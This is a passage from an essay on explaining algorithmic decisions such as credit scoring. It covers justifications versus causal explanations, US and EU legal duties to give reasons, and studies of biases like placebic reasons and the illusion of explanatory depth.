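One person can have several of these goals in turn. The applicant might first ask whether the prediction is right, since she may not want a loan she can't repay. If the bank convinces her that it probably is, she could stop there. She could also ask how to improve her score before applying again, and then the reply that answered her first question would no longer be enough.

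### Good reasons to prefer a justification

Many users can't judge a mechanism even when they see it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a 2022 panel suggests that doctors and patients often want to know that a model is adequately tested and behaves reliably, while technical information about its parameters may be useful mainly to developers. A doctor who can read a clinical trial but not a neural network has good reason to ask for test results, because she can evaluate them.

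Lawyers seem to have a similar difficulty. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) describes earlier studies in which he and his colleagues showed lawyers the output of common explanation methods. In one study, the software had marked the fragments of text that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers weren't sure what to make of the markings, because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Their complaint is partly about the display, and a better display might have given them the same causes in a form they could use.

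Reading explanations also takes time. If a nurse receives 60 alerts in a shift and spends two minutes reading each explanation, she loses two hours she could have spent with patients. If 95% of the alerts are correct, 57 of the 60 explanations will only confirm what she would have done anyway. She would do better to rely on the success rate for routine alerts and read the explanation when an alert conflicts with what she sees at the bedside.

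Zerilli imagines a local council that bans buildings above a certain height. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, or it could state the two or three considerations that mattered to most of them, such as protecting nearby recreational facilities. The short statement is more useful to a resident who wants to judge the ban, because the scans would bury what she needs to know under detail.

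Many users also have to justify their decisions to somebody else. A doctor has to tell a patient why a treatment is right for him, and an auditor has to satisfy a client and perhaps a regulator. These people want evidence and accepted standards, and few would be satisfied with a description of a network's weights. But a professional may come to prefer whatever protects her from criticism, even when something else would better show her that the system is wrong.

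In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to assess the conclusions of a simulated expert system and showed them three types of explanation. A *trace* listed the steps by which the system had reached a conclusion, a *justification* gave the rationale behind a step, and a *strategy* described the system's overall plan for solving the problem. Justifications changed the auditors' belief in the conclusions the most.

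This result is often relevant to the design of explanations, but it doesn't show that users are satisfied with an accuracy figure. Ye and Johnson used "justification" much as Clancey did, for the knowledge of the subject that supports a rule. An auditor who reads why a change in the accounts points to a particular error learns something about auditing and can check whether the reasoning fits the client. The study was also small, and it measured whether the auditors accepted the advice. Ye and Johnson expected the finding to carry over to other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. In those fields, people could take a long time to notice that a convincingly argued conclusion is wrong.

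Some preferences for justification have worse grounds than these, including mistaken beliefs about how well people understand one another's decisions.

### What the public wants when accuracy and explanation conflict

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People generally wanted AI systems whose decisions someone could explain, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to trade explanation against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, including in those situations.

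The two findings are compatible. Someone waiting for an organ transplant has more reason than someone choosing a film to care how the system decides, but she also has more to lose if it decides badly. She might accept going without an explanation and still feel the loss, so the second finding doesn't mean that she regards an accuracy figure as an explanation.

For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two citizens' juries in the UK, which gave people much longer to think than the few minutes a survey allows. Each jury had 18 members of the public and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted on which they would prefer in each of four situations, involving strokes, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice.

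The jurors favoured accuracy in the medical cases, but in the other two they valued explainability at least as much. They defended accuracy by citing the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. They argued that explainability would let people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and would make bias easier to find and correct.

High stakes alone don't explain this difference, because a criminal justice decision can also change someone's life. Judging by the jurors' arguments, it may also matter that a stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right and can't change it by behaving differently, whereas a rejected job applicant may want to know what to improve before applying again. People may also disagree about what makes a good employee, while doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a stroke. In the table's terms, the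 medical cases mostly involve accepting an answer, and the others more often involve contesting or changing one.

Thirty-six jurors are too few to show what the British public wants, and they were considering imaginary systems whose accuracy they knew. The results are still evidence against a single rule for all fields. But they don't establish what an individual is entitled to. Even if most people would accept an unexplained kidney allocation, a patient who suspects that the hospital has mixed up her records needs to see what data the system used.

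### A double standard for machines

Human decision-makers rarely give a full causal account of their decisions, and people seldom ask them for one. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that the demand for transparent AI may therefore be a double standard. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and worry that regulators hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have suggested a similar reason why attitudes to human and automated decisions differ, which is that we tend to believe wrongly that we understand how other people decide.

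In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

Evidence such as the shoppers' explanations of their choice between identical stockings supports the first premise. If a loan officer's account of his own decision is no better than theirs, it seems unfair to reject a model because nobody can trace its calculations.

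Zerilli develops the positive side of this view in a 2022 paper. He argues that when a machine takes over a job that a person used to do, we should start by holding it to the norms that governed the person. Those norms call for explanations that cite beliefs and aims. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means interpreting something as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can understand why a chess computer moved its knight by treating it as wanting to win and as ranking that move above the others, without following the electrons inside it.

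In Zerilli's view, an explanation of this kind is often sufficient for judging a decision if it is short enough to understand and tracks the system's behaviour, so that one can predict what the system would do with other inputs. It doesn't have to describe the internal steps. He imagines a risk assessment tool that associates a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality. Anyone who learned only those two "beliefs" would have grounds to challenge the legality of the score.

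He makes exceptions for malfunctions and for recommendations that rest on a correlation nobody can make sense of, either of which may require a much deeper account of the system. In some cases of the second kind, even a full account may not be enough, because existing knowledge does not explain the correlation. Someone who knows a system's "beliefs" can also judge its decision only if she knows the relevant norms, just as a person who has never played chess can't tell whether moving the knight was sensible.

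Zerilli's explanations briefly describe what the system relied on, so they are not justifications like the bank's policy or its accuracy figure. The double-standard argument therefore gives little support to a bank that wants to cite only a norm and leave out the factors. At most, it supports leaving out the calculations behind the factors.

Even that conclusion is doubtful when features are correlated. The misleading account of the bail model met both of Zerilli's conditions, since it was short and predicted nearly all of the model's decisions, yet it hid the model's use of race. Zerilli accepts that an explanation can mislead by citing a feature correlated with the one the model used, but he still considers it valuable if it predicts well. Such an explanation is useful for prediction, but it can be worse than none for judging whether the model discriminates, because the reader stops looking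 for evidence of discrimination.

Hill argues that equal opacity doesn't justify treating AI and people alike, because AI is opaque in a very different way. He thinks comparing the amount of transparency therefore misses what worries critics. A loan officer may be unable to say exactly why he distrusted an applicant, but other people have a fair idea of the prejudices and mistakes that loan officers are prone to, and can watch for them. By contrast, nobody could have guessed from experience with human dog-lovers that a classifier would rely on snow.

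In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a limited double standard. They argue that in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people do. Someone who holds such a view can accept that human reasons are often good enough and still ask more of a machine in particular settings.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give a different reply, although they are critics of explainable AI. They argue that the law requires reasons largely because of the effect on the person who has to give them. A judge who knows she must write down her reasons thinks more slowly and carefully, and she may abandon a decision she finds she can't defend. She also cares about her reputation and what a higher court will say. None of this pressure affects a model, whose reasons are only attached to its output.

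They identify four purposes of reason-giving in law: better and more just decisions, due process, respect for people as agents, and the authority of the decision-maker. In their view, machine-generated explanations for end users fail at, or are unsuited to, the first three purposes but serve the last very well. An explanation makes a decision easier to accept whether or not it made the decision better. This serious warning applies at least as strongly to justifications, since their purpose is to show that a decision deserves acceptance.

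Their argument is less convincing about due process. An applicant can use an accurate list of factors to find a mistake in her file, whether the list came from a person or a program. Having to give reasons also might put pressure on a model's owners, even though it puts none on the model. For example, a bank might hesitate to build a model that uses the brand of an applicant's phone if it had to tell every rejected applicant which factors lowered her score.

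Another weakness of the double-standard argument is that the difference could be removed by expecting more of people instead of less of models. If people's poor accounts of their decisions are accepted, that could be a reason to expect more from loan officers. The best objection is practical, because nobody can make a loan officer repeat a decision with a smaller debt in the file to see whether he changes his mind. A scoring model can be tested this way in a fraction of a second. It isn't obviously unfair to ask more of a decision-maker that can easily provide more.

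### Telling people the norms behind a system

Graff argued that a scoring model has no reasons of its own. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want institutions to disclose the reasons of the people who commission and use such a model. They define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, and they explicitly exclude generated text that merely rationalises one decision.

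Every system that makes decisions about people contains human choices. Some systems, such as software for deciding welfare eligibility, carry out rules that officials wrote. Others, such as automated grading, learn from past decisions and absorb the standards behind them. A third kind, which includes predictive policing, works out its own rules for reaching a target that somebody chose. In all of these, a person affected by the system can sensibly ask whether the choice was good.

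They give three reasons for disclosing norms. People affected by a decision want to know whether it is right as well as how it came about, and current explanation tools rarely tell them whether it is right. Knowing the norms also helps people decide whether to accept the decision, and where to complain if they don't. Finally, others can hold an institution to its goals when it has to state them.

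Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, so that counsellors could choose suitable support for them. Austria halted its deployment in 2020. A feature attribution might have shown a jobseeker how much her age lowered her rating, but it would not have shown why the agency thought a prediction of her chances should influence the help she received. She might have objected to that use of the prediction much more than to the weight on age.

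They sketch two information sheets for such a system. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm the people the system targets. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system's development. According to their design principles, a justification should be normative, give several points of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. An agency writing to a jobseeker, for example, should not use the text it prepared for its own lawyers.

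These sheets could tell people things that no causal account of an output contains. But a jobseeker can't tell from a list of principles whether the agency follows them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding another sheet on whether the system meets its principles in practice. That sheet may be the most important of the three, but the agency has the least incentive to write it.

Kolářová and Schmude cite a study by Lee and colleagues of a system for distributing donated food. The people it affected helped choose which values it should prioritise, such as access to food or travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else. This is encouraging, but those people had real influence over the system. Someone who only reads about values an agency chose without her input may react differently.

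In their position paper, they say that the effect of justifications on contesting decisions still needs study. They also warn that, without explanations as evidence, institutions can tune justifications to satisfy readers while concealing a discriminatory system, so they want affected people to receive both justifications and explanations. They say governing institutions should be mainly responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate, since individual complaints can't fix a problem that affects everyone.

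### What US lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected loan applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the decision. It expressly treats two replies as insufficient: that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

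The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Here is how the bank's four replies would do under these rules:

| The bank's reply | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| "Your existing debts took 50 points off your score." | Yes, if debts were a principal reason |
| "The model is right in 95% of cases." | No, because it gives no factor |
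| "People with short job tenure default more often." | No, unless it told her that her own tenure was a principal reason |
| "Our policy is not to lend at this level of debt." | The policy alone is not enough, but her level of debt could be if the bank actually used it |

The commentary also covers cases where the cause of the output seems unrelated to the cause of the outcome. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. US law therefore requires an explanation that may be a very poor justification. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may well be baffled, but she can check whether the lender has the correct car on record.

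To select the principal reasons in a scoring system, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. Suppose that the bank's model adds up points for four factors:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| Payment history | 210 | 205 | +5 |
| Job tenure | 120 | 130 | −10 |
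| Age of accounts | 160 | 150 | +10 |
| Total | 580 | 605 | −25 |

She fell furthest behind on debts, so the bank should name debts first, followed by job tenure. The commentary also permits a comparison with the average for all applicants, which could produce a different order. Either comparison uses the points that made up her score if the model only adds points. When factors interact, the bank first has to decide how much of the score to attribute to each one, which raises the disputes about Shapley values again.

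The same commentary requires loan officers who decide without a scoring system to give reasons that relate to the factors in the applicant's record they actually reviewed. On this point, US credit law applies the same causal standard to people and models. The standard is easier to enforce for a model than for a person, who may be sincerely mistaken about what influenced the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that issues Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse itself by claiming its algorithm is too complex for it to identify the reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

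Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw much more easily than a rule. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and in 2023 Gyevnar and colleagues described the existence and scope of such a right as contested. They also report Edwards and Veale's warning that the right could be an illusion if institutions could keep making poor decisions as long as they supplied explanations that nobody could use.

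National courts had often required little explanation. Górski reports that a court of appeal in Amsterdam required only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, and that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. These weights can mislead the person who asks. For instance, a model might give half its total weight to income, while one applicant's refusal depended on her credit history.

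In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice first widened the range of decisions these rules cover. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that the lender, not the agency, refused the loan.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the right covers, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be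 enough.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it would help her contest the assessment or change it. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking.

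Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right for people affected by a decision that relied on a system the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must affect them legally or to a similarly significant degree, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This wording could cover both explanation and justification, since the main elements of a decision could be the factors in a score or the grounds for a refusal.

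Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski therefore concludes that credit scoring falls instead under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. The directive also covers more cases than the GDPR's rules, because it applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing.

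### The case for justifiable credit decisions

Górski argues that the right to an explanation in credit law should include a right to a legal justification. In his view, technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use. Developers built these methods to find faults in their own models, and a person with no training can't do much with a table of weights.

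Górski compares the bank with a court. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired as she reached her decision or how her mind wandered during the hearing. He likewise wants a lender to give a convincing account of the facts and of the legal and contractual provisions, with reasoning that the applicant and a supervisory body can follow.

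The comparison with judges also counts against justifying an answer only by the system's accuracy. A judge may consult an expert when a case needs specialist knowledge, but her judgment can't consist of the statement that the expert has decided. Górski argues that, in the same way, a bank can't simply report that a scoring system gave the answer. A bank that cited only the system's 95% accuracy would be doing much the same thing, adding only that the system is usually right.

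His criticism is strongest against raw technical output, and the Court of Justice also rejected the bare formula. But a legal argument is not the only alternative to a table of weights. "Your debts cost you 50 points, and you would have been accepted if you had owed £4,000 less" is a causal explanation that needs no mathematics, and the applicant can see from it what to change.

The comparison with a judge also fails because refuting the bank's justification may not change the decision. A higher court can overturn a judge's decision if it finds that the written reasons don't support it. But if the applicant refutes the bank's legal argument and the model never used it, the model will still give her a score of 580. Her challenge can affect the score only if the justification includes the facts that the model relied on.

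Górski's proposal is less opposed to explanation than his title suggests. He wants the right to cover both a technical explanation and a legal justification. He suggests that a language model could write the justification from the details of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. This could work well if the bank checked that every factor in the text had affected the score. Without that check, a language model could write a persuasive legal argument for a refusal that was caused by a data entry error.

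## How biases make an insufficient explanation seem adequate

An applicant who was refused because of a data entry error may get a letter that defends the refusal with a persuasive legal argument, and finish it feeling that she understands why she was refused. Philosophers call this feeling the *sense of understanding*. Understanding is more like a skill, since someone who understands a refusal can say what would have changed it, or notice an entry in her record that shouldn't be there. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy of science paper, argues that people often have this feeling when they lack the skill.

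The philosopher J. D. Trout made a similar argument in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He attributes much of the feeling of understanding to two biases. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been predictable once people know it, and overconfidence makes them too sure of their own judgements. Neither bias depends on whether an explanation is true, so a scientist who accepts a theory because it feels illuminating is relying on a feeling that a false theory could also have given her.

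In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that a sense of clarity is one signal people use to decide that they have looked into a question for long enough. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so relying on this signal usually saves effort. But anyone who can make people feel that a matter is clear can also get them to stop asking about it. Conspiracy theories are one of his examples, because they give believers a quick explanation for almost anything that happens. If the applicant stopped early, she would never ask to see her file.

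Trout and Nguyen rely on philosophical argument and on other people's experiments. Most of the experiments test the narrower claim that people will accept or feel satisfied by an explanation that gives them little or no information. The evidence for this is much better for some biases than for others.

### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known experiment. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing they couldn't infer from the request itself. Langer and colleagues called this *placebic* information, after the placebo, a pill with no active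 ingredient.

If people were thinking about what they heard, the empty reason should have worked no better than no reason. But if they were granting favours out of habit whenever a reason was given, the empty reason should have worked as well as the real one. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and the favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter.

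| What the person heard | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Request and empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Request and real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

An empty reason made people more likely to agree to a small favour, which fits the habit, but it made no difference for a large one. Langer and colleagues attribute this to the longer wait that a large favour involved, which gave people a motive to pay attention and so notice that the reason was empty.

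The famous finding that an empty reason makes people more likely to agree to small favours depends on 14 people agreeing instead of 9. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The evidence that the effect disappears for large favours is weaker, because the difference between the effects for small and large favours is 33 points with a standard error of 19. With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

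Three quarters of the people who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused. Later writers often leave the large favours out. For example, Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation".

Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. They expected people used to formal letters to return it more often when the covering letter had a conventional form, such as a polite request with a signature. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with conventional letters and 32% of the rest. The people from the directory showed the opposite pattern, returning 20% and 37%. The researchers suggested afterwards that this group was used to a different kind of letter. They may be right, but an explanation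 devised after seeing the results is weak support for the theory.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, challenged the copier result in four studies. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when she said "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, fewer again agreed when the reason was within the speaker's control than when the original wordings were used, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the lesson most readers have taken from the copier experiment.

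Folkes's results show that people listen closely enough to notice a bad reason. They don't rule out that people accept an empty one, because "I have to make copies" contains nothing to object to. This matters for automated decisions because a bank can easily avoid reasons that sound bad by giving an empty one, such as "Our system assessed your circumstances carefully."

### Empty explanations in software

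Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the copier experiment to a phone app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read that the app calculated calories, nutritional values and body mass index from the mother's details, and were told how certain it was of its recommendations.

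Two of the people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of those who saw empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

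With ten people per group, these numbers are only suggestive. Even the gap between no salads and four would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the explanations made no difference. The "real" explanations also did not describe a working algorithm, because the app had none and the researchers had simulated the recommendations. The participants, who all had a background in information technology, had no way to find this out.

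Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test in which participants could learn something. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Waiting brings higher monthly payments, so it suits people who will live a long time. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third got useful ones, such as pointing out that the person would live long enough to gain from higher payments.

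The empty explanation about filing at 70 is a bare justification because it assures the reader that the answer is correct without mentioning anything that makes it correct. In a test on ten new cases, people who had read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. The useful explanations were clearly better than the empty ones. Their advantage over no explanations was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned, but not for the size of people's errors.

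Participants were about equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were useful or empty. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to be more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, but they found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice session, the only rating that all three groups gave. This conflicts with the diet app result. One possible reason is that people in the pension study saw how far off each of their answers was, so they had some evidence of whether they were learning, while users of the diet app never found out whether the mother lost any weight.

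Results from other studies are also mixed. Shymanski and colleagues report that in a study by Pias and colleagues, empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when it explained its answers by highlighting parts of each picture that made little sense to a human.

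That last result resembles Folkes's. An explanation that highlights the wrong part of a picture looks wrong, much as "I don't want to wait" sounds rude, but nothing stands out in a sentence that merely repeats the question. If this is right, users are more likely to reject strange explanations than empty ones, and they may find a faithful account of a strange model less convincing than an account with no information in it.

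### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

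People lowered their ratings after trying to write their own explanations. Other researchers have calculated from the original data that the drop was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. Gaviria and Corredor report that later studies have found this drop in children, novices and experts, and for subjects from household devices to public policies. It is therefore far better established than the copier effect.

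According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. Someone who claims to know the capital of Peru can check at once by trying to name it, but someone who claims to know how a lock works may picture the key turning and the bolt sliding back without noticing that she has no idea what happens in between.

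Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suggest that people partly confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. They asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half saw the devices whole, and half saw them with their parts exposed (a dismantled stapler, for example). The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were lower for every exposed device except a spray bottle, which was rated almost the same either way.

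The students could see more of the mechanism but felt they understood it less, which shows that people's sense of understanding depends on what they are thinking about when asked. This doesn't prove that the lower ratings were more accurate, since a table full of springs might intimidate someone who understands staplers well.

Zemla and Corral summarise an experiment on political policies by Fernbach and colleagues. People who explained step by step how a policy would work then lowered their ratings of how well they understood it. The ratings of people who instead listed reasons for the policy did not fall significantly. By giving reasons, people can justify something fluently without discovering that they don't know how it works. Similarly, a loan officer who can give three good reasons for a refusal may never find out that he doesn't know how the model arrived at it.

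It is less clear why trying to explain lowers people's ratings. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so discovering a gap in what they know about the thing they rated can't be the whole reason. Failing to explain a zip, for example, can't show people what they don't know about earthquakes. It may remind them that they generally know less than they assume, or make them use the scale more strictly. Either way, asking people to explain seems to make them more cautious, but it doesn't necessarily show them which part of an explanation is missing.

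The illusion also affects people who receive explanations of AI systems. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a system after reading explanations of its individual decisions, but rated their understanding lower after answering test questions about it. The explanations were true but limited, because a user who knows what lowered one applicant's score can infer little about how the model would treat the next one.

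People may also mistake other people's knowledge for their own. Zemla and Corral report that people think they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it, or when they have access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, people will increasingly feel they know whatever they could look up. If so, a bank might make an applicant feel better informed just by telling her that its engineers can explain every score, even if none of them explains hers.

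### Irrelevant technical detail

An explanation can contain real information that has no bearing on the question. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others only restated the finding. Half of each kind also included a sentence about the brain, for example that scans had shown activity in the frontal lobes. The sentence added nothing to the explanation, since nobody doubts that psychological processes happen in the brain.

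Eighty-one adults with no training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to +3. They gave the bad explanations an average of −0.73 without an irrelevant sentence about the brain and 0.16 with it, so the added sentence made poor explanations seem barely acceptable. It made almost no difference to ratings of the good explanations. The added sentence also impressed students who had taken a neuroscience course, but not experts.

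Later research confirmed part of this. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, and did so more than irrelevant material from social science or other hard sciences. But it raised the ratings of good explanations as well as bad ones, which contradicts the original suggestion that technical detail mainly conceals bad reasoning. Readers can still tell a good explanation from a circular one when both mention the brain, but they rate both too highly.

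A related claim about brain images has replicated less well. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people found an article more convincing when it came with an image of a brain. Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated the study ten times with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and concluded that the image had little or no effect. Zemla and Corral cite a different study, by Ikeda and colleagues, in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after seeing brain images than after seeing a bar graph of the same data. Both findings could be right, because believing an article is different from feeling that one understands it. But after so many failed replications, a single positive study of brain images is weak evidence.

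Interesting but irrelevant facts can also interfere with learning. In an experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people who heard a lecture on how lightning forms remembered less of it if the lecturer had added facts such as how many Americans lightning kills each year. In another study, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves, even though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

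A bank could give the same kind of detail without lying, for example by telling the applicant that a gradient-boosted ensemble had evaluated 214 variables to produce her score. If true, this would apply to every applicant, so she would learn no more about why she was refused than she does from "95% accurate".

### Simple causes

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people to diagnose aliens that each had two symptoms. Either one disease could have caused both symptoms, or two diseases could have caused one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, they preferred the single disease.

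That is often sensible. If each disease independently affects one alien in 50, the probability of having the single disease is 1/50, while the probability of having both of the other two is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1/2,500. But if the single disease affects one alien in 1,000 and each of the others affects one in 20, the probability of having both of the others is 1/400, which makes the pair two and a half times as likely as the single disease.

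Lombrozo gave people frequencies that made two diseases a more likely explanation than one, and found that many still chose the single disease. Most people accepted two causes only when the evidence for them was disproportionately strong. Some who chose the simple but unlikely explanation then overestimated how common its disease was, changing their beliefs about the facts to fit the explanation. When the frequencies left no doubt that two diseases were the cause, people did choose them.

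The preference may not extend far beyond such puzzles. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge real answers to questions from the internet, and people preferred answers with more causal mechanisms. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. One disease could fully account for the aliens' symptoms, but an everyday event such as a currency losing its value may seem to need several causes.

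Both preferences can mislead people about a scoring model. The applicant lost points for her debts and her short job tenure and gained a few for her payment history. If the bank blames only her debts, its account is simple and sounds complete. If it adds a fluent paragraph on the economy, interest rates and the risks of lending to people who have just changed jobs, her refusal may seem inevitable, even though paying off £4,000 would have reversed it.

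### A plausible story in place of evidence

To show that something caused an event, one needs evidence that it was present and made a difference. People often describe how it *could* have caused the event instead, which isn't enough. For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people about questions such as why prisoners return to crime after release and why children fail at school. She asked them what they thought the cause was and how they could show they were right.

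Many people answered the second question by retelling the story in more detail. Someone who blamed school failure on problems at home might describe a child who lies awake listening to his parents argue and then can't concentrate in class. Kuhn calls this *pseudoevidence*. Such a story makes the cause easier to imagine, but it would sound just as convincing even if most school failure had other causes. A comparison between children with and without problems at home, for example, would be evidence.

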